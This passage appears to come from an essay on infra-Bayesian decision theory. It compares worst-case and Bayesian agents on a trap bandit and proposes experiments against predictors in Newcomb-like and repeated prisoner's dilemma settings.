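The fault is also easy to avoid. If a Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns risky worlds a probability of r, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10r, which is below 0.3 whenever r is above 0.04. So a Bayesian who had no idea how common risky worlds are, and set r to 1/2, would avoid the trap just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The result still has some value, because designers sometimes give a disaster far too low a probability, and the worst-case rule protects an agent from that mistake as long as its set includes the disaster.

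That protection lowers the agent's reward in a safe world. The two arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It earned about 30 when it could have earned 70. It would never learn that it was being too careful, because the arm it prefers behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. Going by the medians, its caution reduces regret by about 600 in a risky world, compared with the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior, and adds about 39 in a safe one. Caution therefore lowers regret on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

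Kosoy's remedy for excessive caution is a prior over several sets. Suppose the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that the world is certainly safe, and 1 − w to the set that allows both safe and risky worlds. Once it knows which arm pays more often, that arm is worth 0.7w − 9.3(1 − w), which is above 0.3 only if w is above 0.96. This agent makes the same choice as a Bayesian who gives risky worlds a probability of 1 − w. Reducing the losses from caution therefore requires someone to choose w, even though the set was supposed to make that kind of number unnecessary.

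The cautious agent also doesn't know in advance which arm is the trap. In about one run in twenty, it pulled the trapped arm fifteen times or more while finding out. In this experiment it could carry on afterwards, but if one of two unfamiliar actions does permanent damage and nothing indicates which, no learner of either kind can guarantee low regret.

The trap bandit has no predictor. The program sets the trap's location before the first pull, regardless of the agent's policy.

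### A predictor that the prior leaves out

Kosoy justifies the worst-case rule by a guarantee that holds whenever the truth lies inside the agent's set, and an experiment should test that guarantee. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she says it is very hard to guarantee anything for a Bayesian agent in an arbitrary environment that its prior excludes.

To test whether this matters, an experiment should use a predictor that follows a rule that the Bayesian's prior excludes but one of the infra-Bayesian agent's sets allows. The bet on one of two questions would work well, because the predictor could run a copy of the learner, see how it would bet on each question and ask the one the learner would get wrong. The learners should play for many rounds, since a Bayesian that starts badly may recover. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes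 repeated versions of several other problems, including Newcomb's problem with a predictor that sometimes errs. Small versions of these might be simple enough to solve by brute force.

The Bayesian agent should be as strong as its defenders can make it. It should compare whole policies, experiment, and spread its prior over many ways a predictor might respond to it. Some of its hypotheses should describe a predictor's behaviour without reproducing the process behind it. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a Bayesian agent of this sort theoretically, in a repeated game against an identical agent. One of its hypotheses is that the other player copies its action.

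The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy is above 3/7, shows how much such a hypothesis can help. Suppose two identical Bayesians each give a probability of 0.1 to facing a copy and 0.9 to facing an opponent who tosses a coin, and care only about the current round. Both defect at first. Their moves match every round, whereas a coin-tosser's would match only half the time, so the odds in favour of a copy double each round. After three rounds the probability is 0.47, and both cooperate from then on. Neither is copying the other or has the other's strategy in its prior, but the short hypothesis predicts every move correctly. An experiment would therefore prove little if it left hypotheses like this out of the Bayesian's prior.

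The experiments should also include Exp3, because it needs neither a prior nor a set. There should be too many policies for Exp3 to try one by one, or it would probably come close to V* without any of the new mathematics. All the learners should get the same computing time, since the dispute is about agents with limited resources. The results should include regret against both the best policy and V*, so that readers can see how much performance a learner gives up for the worst-case guarantee.

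If the Bayesian agent kept losing to the predictor while the infra-Bayesian agent earned V*, Kosoy and Appel would have evidence that the hypothesis missing from the Bayesian's prior actually hurts its performance. If a strong Bayesian agent also earned V*, the missing hypothesis would matter much less than they think, at least for predictors of that kind.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the two kinds of agent. Kosoy and Pathak's paper from that month proves theorems and reports no experiments. Aryal and colleagues say some work on extending their program is under way, and the main aim is to handle decisions with several steps.
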